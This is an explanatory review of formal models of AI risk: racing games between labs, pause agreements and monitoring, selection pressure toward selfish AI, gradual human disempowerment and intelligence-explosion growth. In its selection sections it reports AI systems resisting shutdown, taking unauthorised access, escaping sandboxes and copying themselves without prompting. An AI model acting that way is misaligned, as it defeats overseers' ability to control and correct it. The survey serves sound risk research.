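In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing the most advanced AI development so that safety research and institutions can catch up. The heads of other leading American AI companies soon voiced support, while critics warned that government intervention could mainly protect those companies' profits (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*). On 29 September, the chipmaker Nvidia and five AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is voluntary and does not limit the speed of development. The one-page pact calls for four layers of controls and auditing, and Amodei called it only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

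One-shot games can't show whether companies would slow down without a binding rule, or how many months a rule would add, because nothing in them takes time. Two models from the autumn of 2026 include time.

### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms each choose a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and can change it at any moment. A firm's capability is the total of its past speeds, and the frontier is the leading firm's capability. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research or society's preparations, rises at a fixed rate between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits can strike at any time, with a hazard rate that depends on how far the frontier is above the threshold.

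Firm i earns exp(αA_i − βA_j) at each moment, where A_i is its own capability, A_j is its rival's, and α is larger than β. A firm's own progress raises its profit, its rival's progress lowers it, and equal progress raises both firms' profits. The firms discount future profits at rate r.

Suppose the firms are level with each other and with the threshold, and the hazard above the threshold is a constant λ. If both move at speed g, they stay on the threshold, their profits grow at rate g(α − β) and no disaster ever happens. If both race, their profits grow at the faster rate α − β until a disaster ends them. Per unit of current profit, the two paths are worth

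- pacing together: 1/(r − g(α − β))
- racing together: 1/(r + λ − (α − β))

Pacing together is worth more when λ > (1 − g)(α − β). If its rival will race regardless, a firm that slows down loses (1 − g)α of profit growth and gets nothing back from the rival, so it prefers to race unless λ > (1 − g)α.

If the hazard rises with distance, Fudenberg and Koh replace λ with an effective hazard, the constant rate that would give racing from the threshold the same value. The two cutoffs divide the possibilities into three regions.

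| Effective hazard | Equilibria when both firms start on the threshold |
| --- | --- |
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing; permanent pacing can't last |
| Between the cutoffs | Both racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing; racing at all times can't last |

Faster safety progress, a greater hazard and more patient firms all favour pacing. A greater hazard can therefore make disaster less likely by moving the firms from the top row of the table to the bottom one. In Tan's game the shared loss cancelled out because somebody would deploy anyway, but in this model a leading firm that slows down postpones the danger for as long as it stays ahead.

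### Why the middle region blocks prediction

Fudenberg and Koh give an example with α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5, which puts the cutoffs at 0.5 and 1. The effective hazard is 0.9. Each firm gets 0.400 if both pace and 0.345 if both race, so both would rather pace. But a firm slightly ahead of a rival that always races gets only 0.340 if it slows down until the rival catches up, so it races too.

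If both firms pace, the probability of disaster is zero at every date. If both race, the hazard in this example grows in proportion to the distance above the threshold, and the probability of disaster is 33 percent by time 0.5 and 80 percent by time 1. Every parameter is the same in the two cases, so someone who knew them all could say only that the chance of disaster by time 1 is between zero and 80 percent. To narrow that range, they would need to know what each firm expects the other to do.

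For some parameter values, Fudenberg and Koh also derive an upper limit on the probability of disaster by each date that holds in every equilibrium. The limit is uninformative in the middle region, because the most dangerous path available, racing, is itself an equilibrium.

Pacing also becomes harder to sustain if firms learn of each other's progress late, because a firm can then speed up in secret and build a lead that it keeps after its rival responds. With the same values and a constant hazard of 0.9, pacing can last only if the delay between developing a model and revealing it is at most 0.61 units of time. Nobody has established how long a unit is in calendar time. If firms discount profits at 10 percent a year, r = 3 means that one unit is 30 years, so the longest tolerable delay would be 18 years. Fudenberg and Koh chose the values to illustrate the equilibria, so this figure is not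 an estimate for real companies.

### How long the takeoff period lasts

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, builds a model in months. It covers the takeoff period, which begins with an Automated Coder, an AI that automates AI engineering, and ends with an AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Capability F rises from 0 to 1 between these milestones. Four equations describe each lab:

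1. Compute, meaning chips and the facilities to run them, grows as K(t) = K₀ · exp(Gt). It doubles every six months, so G = ln 2/6 per month.
2. Capability grows at the rate dF/dt = φ(F) · (xK)^ε, where x is the share of compute the lab spends on capability research. With ε = 0.5, quadrupling research compute doubles the speed. The function φ(F) rises tenfold over the period because better models speed up research.
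3. Safety knowledge grows at the rate dS/dt = σ. If the lab spends 5 percent of its compute on safety, σ is 0.086 per month.
4. The hazard of a catastrophic failure or loss of control is λ = [h(F) + k(F) · dF/dt] · e^(−S).

The second equation gives the length of the period. Dividing it by φ(F) and adding up both sides from F = 0 to F = 1 gives

∫dF/φ(F) = (xK₀)^ε · (exp(γT) − 1)/γ, with γ = εG

where T is the arrival date, counted from the start of the takeoff period. The left side is the same whatever share x the lab chooses. The right side must therefore have the same value at any x as it has at full speed, when the lab spends a share x₀ = 50 percent and takes T₀ = 18 months. This gives

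exp(γT) = 1 + (x₀/x)^ε · (exp(γT₀) − 1)

Since γ = ln 2/12, exp(γT) equals 2^(T/12). At full speed this is 2^1.5, or 2.83. If the lab halves its research share to 25 percent, the right side becomes 1 + 1.414 × 1.83 = 3.59, and T = 12 · log₂(3.59) = 22.1 months. Halving the share delays arrival by only about four months, because a slower lab has more compute by the time it reaches each level.

The function φ has dropped out. Once we know that the period takes 18 months at full speed, we don't need to know how strongly AI speeds up AI research to work out the delay. We do need to know how fast compute grows, especially for long delays, as the formula shows:

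| Research share | Compute doubles every 6 months | Every 12 months | Compute stays constant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 18 months | 18 months | 18 months |
| 25% | 22 months | 23 months | 25 months |
| 7.7% | 30 months | 35 months | 46 months |
| 0.06% | 69 months | 105 months | 43 years |

### State hazard, step hazard and when slowing adds risk

The hazard equation separates two dangers. State hazard, h(F), comes from keeping a model of a given capability in use, and it builds up over time. Step hazard, k(F) · dF/dt, comes from training a stronger model with properties nobody knows yet, and it builds up with every gain in capability, however long the gain takes. Safety knowledge reduces both. At the full-speed rate of learning, a year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later level to 36 percent of what it would have been.

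In Gan's main scenario, the hazard totals 1.39 over a full-speed takeoff, which means a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Three-quarters of that hazard falls in the second half of the rise in capability, which happens in the last three months. The hazard therefore averages about 2 percent a month for the first 15 months and about 35 percent a month after that.

Slowing down gives safety knowledge more time to build up, but it also adds months of state hazard. If safety research achieved nothing (σ = 0), slowing down would only add risk. With σ = 0.086, a one-month pause reduces all the hazard still ahead by about 8 percent but adds a month of state hazard at the current level. We can compare these effects using Gan's fitted values if the pause is brief, safety research continues at its usual rate, and the lab then resumes the same path.

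| When the pause happens | Hazard removed, per month of pause | Hazard added, per month of pause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At the start | 0.119 | 0.002 |
| Month 12 | 0.106 | 0.018 |
| Month 15 | 0.090 | 0.051 |
| Month 16 | 0.079 | 0.088 |
| Month 17.5 | 0.037 | 0.303 |

In Gan's main scenario, a pause reduces risk until just before month 16 and adds to it afterwards, when the models in use are already very dangerous and little of the climb remains. This conflicts with the advice in *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group most wants to slow AI development late in the period, partly because more capable AIs could then help with safety research. Gan's main scenario omits this benefit by keeping σ constant. For a pause to break even, σ would need to be only about a tenth higher at month 16, but about eight times higher at month 17.5.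 Whether a late pause helps therefore depends on how much AI improves safety research and whether the models in use keep running during the pause.

### Why racing labs accept more risk

Three labs compete for a commercial prize in Gan's model, and each chooses one research share for the whole period. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds of winning against a rival by e^κ. With κ = 0.075, a one-year lead multiplies the odds by about 2.5. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three.

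V is the hazard removed by slowing research enough to arrive one month later. Under a shared rule, every lab has the same research share, set to maximise their joint payoff. The labs then arrive together, so delay doesn't change who wins, and the only loss from delay is discounting, at a rate r of 0.25 percent a month. The labs should keep slowing down until V falls to r.

A lab that slows down alone removes only V/N of the industry's hazard, where N is the number of labs. Besides r, it loses κπ(N − 1)/N through worse odds of winning, where π is the prize's share of what the labs stand to gain. Setting the benefit equal to the cost and multiplying by N gives the point at which a racing lab stops slowing down:

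V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

With N = 3 and π = 0.5, this is 0.75 + 7.5, or about 8.3 percent a month. A racing lab therefore turns down a month's delay unless it removes 33 times as much hazard as the common rule would require. The results include:

| Case | Research share | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four racing labs | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
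| Two racing labs | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three racing labs, κ halved | 8% | 29.4 months | 49% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

These figures assume that labs spend 5 percent of their compute on safety. If all of them spend 25 percent, the chance of catastrophe is 53.6 percent under racing and 4.1 percent under a common rule.

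Gan's model quantifies the claim that more competition means more danger. Going from two labs to three shortens the takeoff period by almost ten months and raises the chance of catastrophe by 22 percentage points. Gan here gives every lab the same compute regardless of how many labs there are, and holds the industry's total hazard fixed at any given research share.

The 69-month delay is also the best one for the labs alone, because the calculation leaves out the public's losses in a catastrophe and customers' gains from better AI. A country worried about a foreign rival might accept only a year's delay. A common rule would then reduce the chance of catastrophe only to 47 percent, compared with 5.8 percent for the 69-month delay.

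### Which numbers somebody has measured

Gan took the 18 months and 75 percent for three racing labs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and then chose κ so that racing labs would spend 50 percent of their compute on research. The group offered its numbers "for the sake of example", not as predictions, and said it was highly uncertain about takeoff speed and the difficulty of alignment. In the same example, rules that cap each company's risk reduce the chance of an AI takeover from 75 to about 40 percent. Gan assumes that a 12-month pause at the start would have the same effect, and works out σ from that.

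| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Growth of compute | Doubles every 6 months | Assumption, close to a measured trend |
| Full-speed takeoff period | 18 months | AI Futures Project's judgement |
| Chance of catastrophe at full speed | 75% | AI Futures Project's judgement |
| Chance with risk rules | 40% | AI Futures Project's judgement |
| Number of labs | 3 | AI Futures Project's example |
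| Compute for research and for safety | 50% and 5% | Assumption |
| Effect of compute and of better models on research | ε = 0.5; tenfold speed-up | Assumption |
| State hazard's share of the total | Half | Assumption |
| Hazard in the second half of the climb | Three-quarters | Assumption |
| Discount rate and prize share | 3% a year; half | Assumption |
| Safety learning, σ | 0.086 per month | Fitted to the 40% |
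| Value of a head start, κ | 0.075 per month | Fitted to the 50% research share |

Only the growth of compute has much data behind it. A companion paper, Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), cites evidence that the compute used to train machine-learning models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. Even this evidence is an imperfect match, because the model requires the growth of a lab's total compute. The same paper notes that nobody has measured how much hazard a month of safety research removes.

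### How the results move, and where the fit fails

The period lasts 69 months under the common rule, and this depends little on the length of a full-speed takeoff. It falls to 63 months if a full-speed takeoff lasts 9 months and rises to 84 if it lasts 36. The productivity of safety research, σ, matters more. If σ is 25 percent higher, the best common research share rises to 0.22 percent, which the arrival formula converts to 58 months. If σ is twice as high, the period lasts about 40 months. More productive research reduces the need for a long delay, and the chance of catastrophe still falls, to 3.5 percent.

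A lower estimate of the danger has a similar effect on timing. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, a common rule reduces it to 3.8 percent and takes about 48 months. The gain from coordinating shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21. Coordinating lowers the risk in both cases, but a government deciding how much delay to accept would care about the difference.

If a full-speed takeoff takes less than about 13 months, the fit fails, because no value of κ makes racing labs choose a 50 percent research share. A shorter takeoff spreads the same total danger over fewer months, so each month at a given capability is more dangerous and a lab avoids more exposure by rushing. At a 50 percent research share, an extra month adds 6.4 percent of exposure if the takeoff takes 9 months, compared with 2.6 percent if it takes 18. The benefit from extra safety knowledge is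 about 11 percent in both cases. In the 9-month case, a lab whose rivals devote 50 percent to research does better by cutting its own research almost to zero or by racing as fast as it can.

This means that Gan's method for finding κ fails in a range that forecasters take seriously, since the median forecasts of takeoff length that Gan cites run from 9 to 18 months. The fit also fails if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 percent, or if state hazard makes up more than about 79 percent of the total. If κ stays at 0.075, labs still race when takeoff is short. They spend 95 percent of their compute on research and finish a 9-month takeoff in 7 months.

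### What the Accord would change

The White House Accord leaves each lab free to choose its research share, so in Gan's model it doesn't slow the race. Its audits could still reduce risk by pushing labs to devote a larger share to safety. If every lab raises its safety share from 5 to 25 percent, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 53.6 percent. The labs also raise their research share to 75 percent, leaving less for customers, because the lower risk lets them race faster. The arrival formula then gives a takeoff period of about 16 months, which ends sooner than it would without the policy.

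Restraint by one lab alone also achieves little. If one lab cuts its research to the common rule's 0.06 percent, its two rivals cut theirs only to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe is still 57 percent.

Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge on speed would not hold, because each lab would gain by speeding up again. Fudenberg and Koh find that such restraint can hold in the middle and upper regions of their model. The conclusions differ because Gan's labs fix their research share for the whole period, so nobody can respond to a lab that breaks its word, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms watch each other and can start racing as soon as a rival does. Whether a real pledge would hold therefore depends partly on how long labs take to notice that a rival has sped up. If noticing and responding takes a year, an 18-month takeoff is at least two-thirds over before any punishment begins.

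### How long an agreement or a promise can last

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026), a second companion paper, centers on detection time. It studies a leading country and a follower six months behind that agree to pause capability research. Compute keeps growing during the pause, so a country that cheats can advance faster the later it starts. If the follower cheated at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up with the halted leader. If it started after a year, it would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7, although the gap in capability would be the same.

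The leader has to discover cheating before the follower catches up. Suppose inspectors find a secret programme at a rate of m per month, and the follower needs w months to catch up. The chance of finding it in time is 1 − exp(−mw). With the payoffs in Gan's example, this deters cheating if mw is at least 0.383. The countries will accept monitoring only up to m = 0.0556, because beyond that its burden exceeds their gain from the agreement. So w must be at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time falls to 6.9 months when the pause has lasted 18.9 months, and after that the agreement can no longer hold voluntarily.

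Halving the cost of monitoring extends the limit to 31.8 months, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. If both countries commit to the same amount of safety research, the limit is 25.5 months. The precision to three figures is misleading, since Gan writes that no evidence guides the values the countries place on survival and strategic control. The result also assumes that being overtaken temporarily is a serious loss in itself. In the example, a leader that waited out a full 36-month pause while the follower cheated would be overtaken but would still reach the final milestone first. The directional result, that an agreement needs faster detection to stay in place as compute grows, is more robust.

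*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* asks whether a regulator could promise both to cap the monthly hazard at around 1 percent and to limit delay to 12 months. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's hazard would be about 57 times the cap. Safety research would have to halve it 5.8 times, and each halving takes 2.9 months even if a lab devotes all its compute to safety. The total is 17.2 months, which fits within the 30 months allowed by the deadline (18 for a full-speed takeoff plus 12 of delay).

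If safety research were only half as productive as Gan assumes, the same work would take 34.4 months and no policy could keep both promises. The productivity of safety research must be at least 57 percent of the fitted value for a government to keep both. Calculating this minimum doesn't require knowing the true productivity.

### From a duration to a date

Gan's takeoff periods begin when an Automated Coder arrives. If that happened in January 2028, three racing labs would reach the final milestone in July 2029, and labs under a common rule would reach it in October 2033, provided no catastrophe came first. If it happened in January 2031, both dates would be three years later. Median estimates of the coder's arrival within the AI Futures Project range from 2027 to 2030, a spread about twice as long as the race. The end date of the slower path also depends on the unmeasured productivity of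 safety research, and doubling that productivity would bring the date forward by more than two years.

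## Selection pressure and the gradual loss of human influence

The racing models describe a few developers deciding how much safety to give up. Two other arguments also rely on competition, but they concern what happens once AI systems are in use almost everywhere. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that companies and armies will keep copying whichever systems spread best, and that those systems will tend to be selfish. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies, states and cultures serve people largely because they need them, and will serve them less as AI takes over the work. Both arguments predict the direction of change but not its speed.

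### Why selection might favour selfish systems

Hendrycks argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour, so the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish. A system is selfish in this sense if it behaves in ways that spread its own design at the expense of others, whether or not it intends to.

The first premise relies on biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, later individuals resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. AI systems seem to meet all three, since developers build different systems, base new ones on old ones, and copy whatever succeeds.

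To support the second premise, Hendrycks compares an agent told never to break the law with one told not to get caught breaking it. The second agent has more options, so it will sometimes earn more, and companies that use it will tend to do better. Similarly, an agent that is hard to switch off will outlast one that is easy to switch off. Animals often cooperate with relatives or with those that return favours, but AI systems aren't related to people and may eventually need nothing from them. Unlike instrumental convergence, this argument doesn't require any agent to work out that power is useful.

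### The Price equation

The Price equation describes how the average level of a trait changes under selection. In its simple form, it is

change in average trait per generation = Cov(fitness, trait) / average fitness

Fitness is the number of successors an individual leaves. The covariance between a trait and fitness is positive if individuals with more of the trait tend to leave more successors, and negative if they tend to leave fewer.

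Suppose three AI models are equally common, and the trait is how often each takes access that nobody gave it.

| Model | Takes unauthorised access | Successors if this helps it spread | Successors if this hurts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10% of tasks | 1 | 3 |
| B | 20% | 2 | 2 |
| C | 30% | 3 | 1 |
| Average in the next generation | | 23.3% | 16.7% |

The average starts at 20 percent and moves by 3.3 points in the first generation, up or down depending on the sign of the covariance. Hendrycks argues that the sign is positive. To calculate the speed, we also need the size of the covariance and the length of a generation. The average initially moves by 6.7 points a year if a generation lasts six months, but by only 1.7 points a year if it lasts two years.

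The same logic works in continuous time. Suppose the number of selfish systems grows faster than the number of others by s per year, and let p be their share of the total. Then

dp/dt = s · p(1 − p)

The odds, p/(1 − p), grow exponentially at rate s. Growing from 1 percent to half the population raises the odds from 1/99 to 1, which takes ln(99)/s years.

| Growth advantage s, per year | From 1 percent to half | From 0.1 percent to half |
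| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4.6 years | 6.9 years |
| 0.1 | 46 years | 69 years |
| 0.02 | 230 years | 345 years |
| Zero or less | never | never |

The same directional argument applies to the first three rows. The change is also hard to see early on. With s = 0.1, the selfish share rises by a tenth of a percentage point in the first year, but by about 2.5 points a year when it is near 50%.

Hendrycks writes that "the number of generations" matters, not absolute time, and that AI could fit many generations into a few minutes. With an advantage of 0.1 per generation, selfish systems need 46 generations to grow from 1 percent of the population to half. That is 23 years if a generation lasts six months, and less than a year if it lasts a week. But fast copying speeds up selection only if something also chooses between the copies that fast. If companies choose an AI supplier once a year, their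 choices can't produce more than one round of selection a year, however often the software copies itself.

### Fitness, generations and inheritance for AI

A model's fitness could mean its number of users, the number of copies running, or the number of later models that developers build from it. A model can score high on one measure and low on another. A closed commercial model with millions of users may have no descendants outside the company, and an openly released model with few direct users may have hundreds of modified versions. Market share would measure fitness by number of users, and the time people keep a model before choosing again would give the length of a generation.

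Inheritance is the least clear of the three. Hendrycks requires only that new versions resemble old ones, which can happen through reused code, training data or imitation. *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* supports part of this with simulations in which selection occurs without reproduction. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that these minimal conditions don't settle how Darwinian the process is. Developers borrow improvements from rival lines and sometimes redesign a system from scratch, so advantages don't stay and build up in small steps within one line.

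The full Price equation has a second term for this:

change in average trait = Cov(fitness, trait)/average fitness + average change between parent and successor, weighted by fitness

Suppose that selection raises the average rate of unauthorised access from 20 to 23.3 percent, as above, but developers retrain every successor to gain unauthorised access a fifth less often than its parent. The new average is 18.7 percent, so the trait declines even though selection favours it. The drop in sandbox escapes between Claude Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2 could be an example of this second term, because the same developer made both models and could change the later one directly. Hendrycks states the conditions more precisely in an appendix, where he sets the second term aside by requiring that successors keep the variation without bias.

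*Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) proposes assessing five properties of an AI system: whether it can create new copies of itself, whether changes persist in those copies, what produces variation, what selects among the variants, and what the system can access, such as cloud computers. These properties alone would show only whether selection can happen. Rana and Singh also want developers to keep lineage records of prompts, memories, tools and modified models. Researchers could combine these records with usage figures and standard behavioural tests to estimate both terms of the equation.

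### Domesticated or feral

Boudry and Friederich mainly object that AI evolution looks more like domestication than evolution in the wild. Breeders select animals for docility, and customers may likewise prefer obedient AI, so even ruthless competition between companies does not necessarily favour selfish systems. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further and argues that people select AI for usefulness, which makes it submissive and sycophantic rather than domineering.

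This disagreement is partly about words. Hendrycks also expects the spread of systems that tell users what they want to hear, and he counts a system as selfish if it spreads by making people dependent on it. A flattering chatbot could therefore be selfish in his account and submissive in the other. But the two accounts do conflict over whether systems that resist control will spread.

Hendrycks answers the domestication objection in three ways. First, developers under pressure choose whatever keeps them competitive, so their deliberate choices are part of natural selection rather than a replacement for it. Second, if one developer breeds out selfishness and its product becomes less competitive, another will sell the selfish version. Third, once people depend on a system, they may be unable to withdraw it. As historical evidence, Hendrycks cites AI's move from rules people could inspect, as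 in the chess computer Deep Blue, to neural networks that perform better but are harder to understand. This is evidence that competition can lead developers to give up a safety property, but it concerns transparency rather than selfishness.

Competition can also favour safety when buyers or regulators punish failure. Hendrycks, arguing for regulation, notes that American commercial aviation deaths fell by 95 percent in 20 years. In the growth model, suppose selfishness adds 0.10 a year to a system's growth, but people find and withdraw selfish systems at a rate of 0.08 a year. The net advantage is 0.02, and selfish systems need 230 years to go from 1 percent to half. If the withdrawal rate is 0.05, they need 92 years, and if it is 0.12, their share shrinks. When the two rates are nearly equal, a small error in either one greatly changes the predicted date.

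Both sides agree that superintelligent AIs reproducing without human supervision would be the most dangerous case, and Boudry and Friederich accept that such AIs could gravely endanger society. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry writes that the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels make a similar distinction between "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which nobody does. Boudry thinks they overstate how close ecosystem scenarios are.

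In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) respond that breeding can go wrong too, because people judge complex systems by their outward behaviour and can easily miss rare, catastrophic failures. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, or broke into other computers to do so. These experiments show that one ingredient of an ecosystem scenario exists, but not how fast unsupervised copies would multiply or how long they would survive. Müller and colleagues want immediate regulation, but say that anyone proposing a timescale should have "restrained confidence" in it, because AI development is secretive and could accelerate itself.

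### Institutions that stop needing people

Kulveit and colleagues don't need selfish AI. In their argument, people can lose control of society even if every AI system does what its owner asks. It has six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures currently serve human interests fairly well, but nothing guarantees this.
2. People keep them that way partly on purpose, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without human labour and thought.
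3. As AI replaces that labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards something harmful, AI may pursue the reward more effectively than people do.
5. Problems in one system spread to others, as when companies use their wealth to change the law.
6. If these systems drift far enough, people permanently lose the ability to command resources or influence outcomes, and may not survive.

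States funded mainly by oil revenue illustrate the third step. They rely less on taxing their citizens, so they have less reason to listen to them. A government funded by taxes on AI profits and defended by automated forces would need its citizens even less.

Organisations that insist on human oversight may lose ground to competitors that delegate to AI. The growth formula applies here too, with s as the growth advantage of firms that delegate. But firms can also copy their rivals instead of being driven out by them. If imitation adds 0.4 a year to an advantage of 0.1, delegating firms' share rises from 1 percent to half in 9 years instead of 46. Borrowing between lineages, which weakens Hendrycks's argument, therefore speeds up the spread of delegation.

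The six steps include an endpoint but no rate. Kulveit and colleagues illustrate one possible path with a simple model in which AI takes over every task, but they assume how long this takes. They also quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who estimated a 40 percent chance that between 2030 and 2040 people will gradually cede control to AI in a way that leads to extinction. This is equivalent to a constant risk of about 5 percent a year over the decade. The dates are Critch's judgement and don't follow from the six steps.

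*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they combine gradual disempowerment with uninterrupted technological progress. A forecaster would have to justify that combination, because AI development itself depends on investors, customers and stable governments.

### Measuring lost influence

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking labour's share of income, AI's share of GDP, how many major corporate decisions AI makes, and how much AI spends without supervision. For culture, they suggest measuring how much widely consumed content comes mainly from AI.

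Each measure could mislead. By their figures, labour's share of American GDP has stayed near 60 percent for over a century, so extrapolating from the past predicts no loss, while their argument predicts a break with the past. In their simple model, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete, so rising wages would be poor evidence that people were keeping their influence. Labour's share could also fall while people kept control through voting or owning capital. Counting the decisions delegated to AI would measure influence more directly, but it would miss cases where a manager approves everything an AI recommends, because the manager is still recorded as having made the decision.

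Several works from 2025 and 2026 try to define or model parts of the process:

- *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) puts the stages in order. General-purpose AI displaces human labour, and people then lose autonomy. It gives no time between stages.
- *Who's in Charge?* (2026) studies disempowerment in real conversations with language models. It expects people to compete first with teams of humans and AI assistants. If those teams are more efficient but their work reflects human values less well, important work could drift away from those values before AI acts alone.
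- *AI amplified democratic backsliding an exploration* describes an index of how exposed states are to AI-assisted erosion of democracy. It uses 29 indicators specific to AI and 88 others, and looks for early triggers because the damage may be hard to reverse.
- *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models one person who takes advice from an AI.

The last of these comes closest to a law of motion. Its index at time t is

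Dis(t) = V_alone − expected V(t)

The index is V_alone minus V(t). V_alone is how well the person could have done without the adviser, and V(t) is how well they can expect to do at time t after dealing with it, both judged by their original values. If someone could have reached 10 alone and can now expect 8, the index is 2. If good advice raises the expected value to 12, the index is −2. Under the model's assumptions, the person becomes less able to secure good outcomes without relying on the advice as the adviser's influence grows. To date this decline, researchers would have to measure how fast that influence grows among real users. The model also doesn't account for advice that changes what the person wants.

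*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) concludes that gradual disempowerment still needs a formal framework, even within the armed forces. It suggests tracking systems over time to detect the loss of human influence early. Repeated measurements could show how fast that influence is declining, which a single survey or index value cannot.

### Whether institutions can push back

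Kulveit and colleagues argue that people's attempts to keep their influence, such as taxing AI, sharing out its profits or requiring human oversight, can move the problem elsewhere. A state that supports citizens who no longer earn wages protects their incomes but gains power over them. Oversight rules also give up some of AI's benefits, so companies have a reason to evade them and countries that adopt them alone are at a disadvantage. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect limits on AI's influence to serve mostly as stopgaps, though they think people can still intervene successfully.

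A simple model shows what this dispute turns on. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) puts human agency on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (strong influence). Call this H, and suppose AI erodes it at rate a while people restore it at rate b. If their ability to push back doesn't depend on how much influence they have left,

dH/dt = −aH + b(1 − H)

If pushing back itself takes influence, as Kulveit and colleagues' argument implies,

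dH/dt = −aH + bH(1 − H)

With b = 0.1 per year and H starting at 1, influence ends up at these levels:

| Erosion rate a, per year | Pushback doesn't need influence | Pushback needs influence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 67% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 50% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 33% | 0% |

People always keep some influence in the first model, but in the second they eventually lose it all if erosion is at least as fast as restoration. With a = 0.2, influence falls to 10 percent in 17 years. If both rates were ten times higher, the endpoint would be the same but the fall would take 1.7 years.

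*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts disempowerment as permanent only if people also lose every realistic means of restoring their influence, and stresses that dependence on AI does not necessarily make disempowerment permanent. In the first model, influence recovers whenever erosion stops. In the second, recovery follows the same equation as the spread of selfish systems. If erosion stopped completely when people had 1 percent of their influence left, they would need 46 years to get back to 50 percent.

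## Self-improving AI: an argument about speed from the start

The argument about self-improving AI is about a rate of change from the start. The mathematician I. J. Good set it out in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He argued that a machine that far surpasses people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines. It could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

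That conclusion doesn't follow just from each machine helping to make the next, because the result also depends on the size of the gains. Suppose each machine takes equally long to design its successor, and the first successor is 10 percent better. If the next gain is 5 percent, the one after that 2.5 percent, and so on, capability levels off about 21 percent above where it started. If every gain is 10 percent, capability grows exponentially at a constant rate. If the gains are 10, 20 and 40 percent, the growth rate rises.

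Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) focuses on the returns on reinvestment, meaning how much further an AI improves when it applies its improved abilities to AI research. Yudkowsky argued, partly from the evolution of the human brain, that these returns don't diminish steeply, but he treated their size as an open problem.

### The growth equation

Let A be AI capability, scaled so that A = 1 at the start. A simple law of motion is

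dA/dt = c · A^(1+δ)

The growth rate, meaning the proportional gain per year, is then c · A^δ. It starts at c, and δ determines whether it rises or falls as A grows. Dividing both sides by A^(1+δ) and adding up from 1 to A gives

(1 − A^(−δ))/δ = ct, so that A(t) = (1 − cδt)^(−1/δ)

If δ is positive, the bracket shrinks to zero and A becomes infinite at

t* = 1/(cδ)

With c = 0.5 per year, the equation gives these times:

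| δ | Years until A = 10 | Years until A = 1,000 | Years until A is infinite |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −0.5 | 8.6 | 122 | never |
| −0.1 | 5.2 | 20 | never |
| 0 | 4.6 | 14 | never |
| 0.1 | 4.1 | 10 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 3.9 | 4 |
| 1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

The sign of δ determines whether growth slows, holds steady or blows up, and its size determines the date. If we know only that δ is positive, we can't predict the date, because t* could be two years or two thousand.

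An argument about risk should also use a finite threshold, such as the level of A at which an AI could overpower people, rather than infinity. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field expects capability to become infinite. Researchers expect some limit to intervene first, and use the equation for growth before that point. The sign of δ matters less for when A reaches a finite level than for whether it becomes infinite. A thousandfold gain takes 10 years if δ is 0.1 and 20 years if δ is −0.1, although only the first process is explosive. The two are also hard to tell apart early on, since they reach A = 10 only about a year apart.

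### Growth that speeds up but never blows up

The equation assumes that progress depends on a power of A, and Ord shows how much depends on this assumption. If dA/dt = f(A) for some other function f, the time to reach infinity is

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from the starting level to infinity

For f(A) = A · ln A, this integral is infinite, so A never blows up, though it still grows faster than any exponential. Starting from 2.7, A reaches 15 after one year, about 1,600 after two and about 530 million after three. So evidence that growth is faster than exponential doesn't show that a blow-up date exists.

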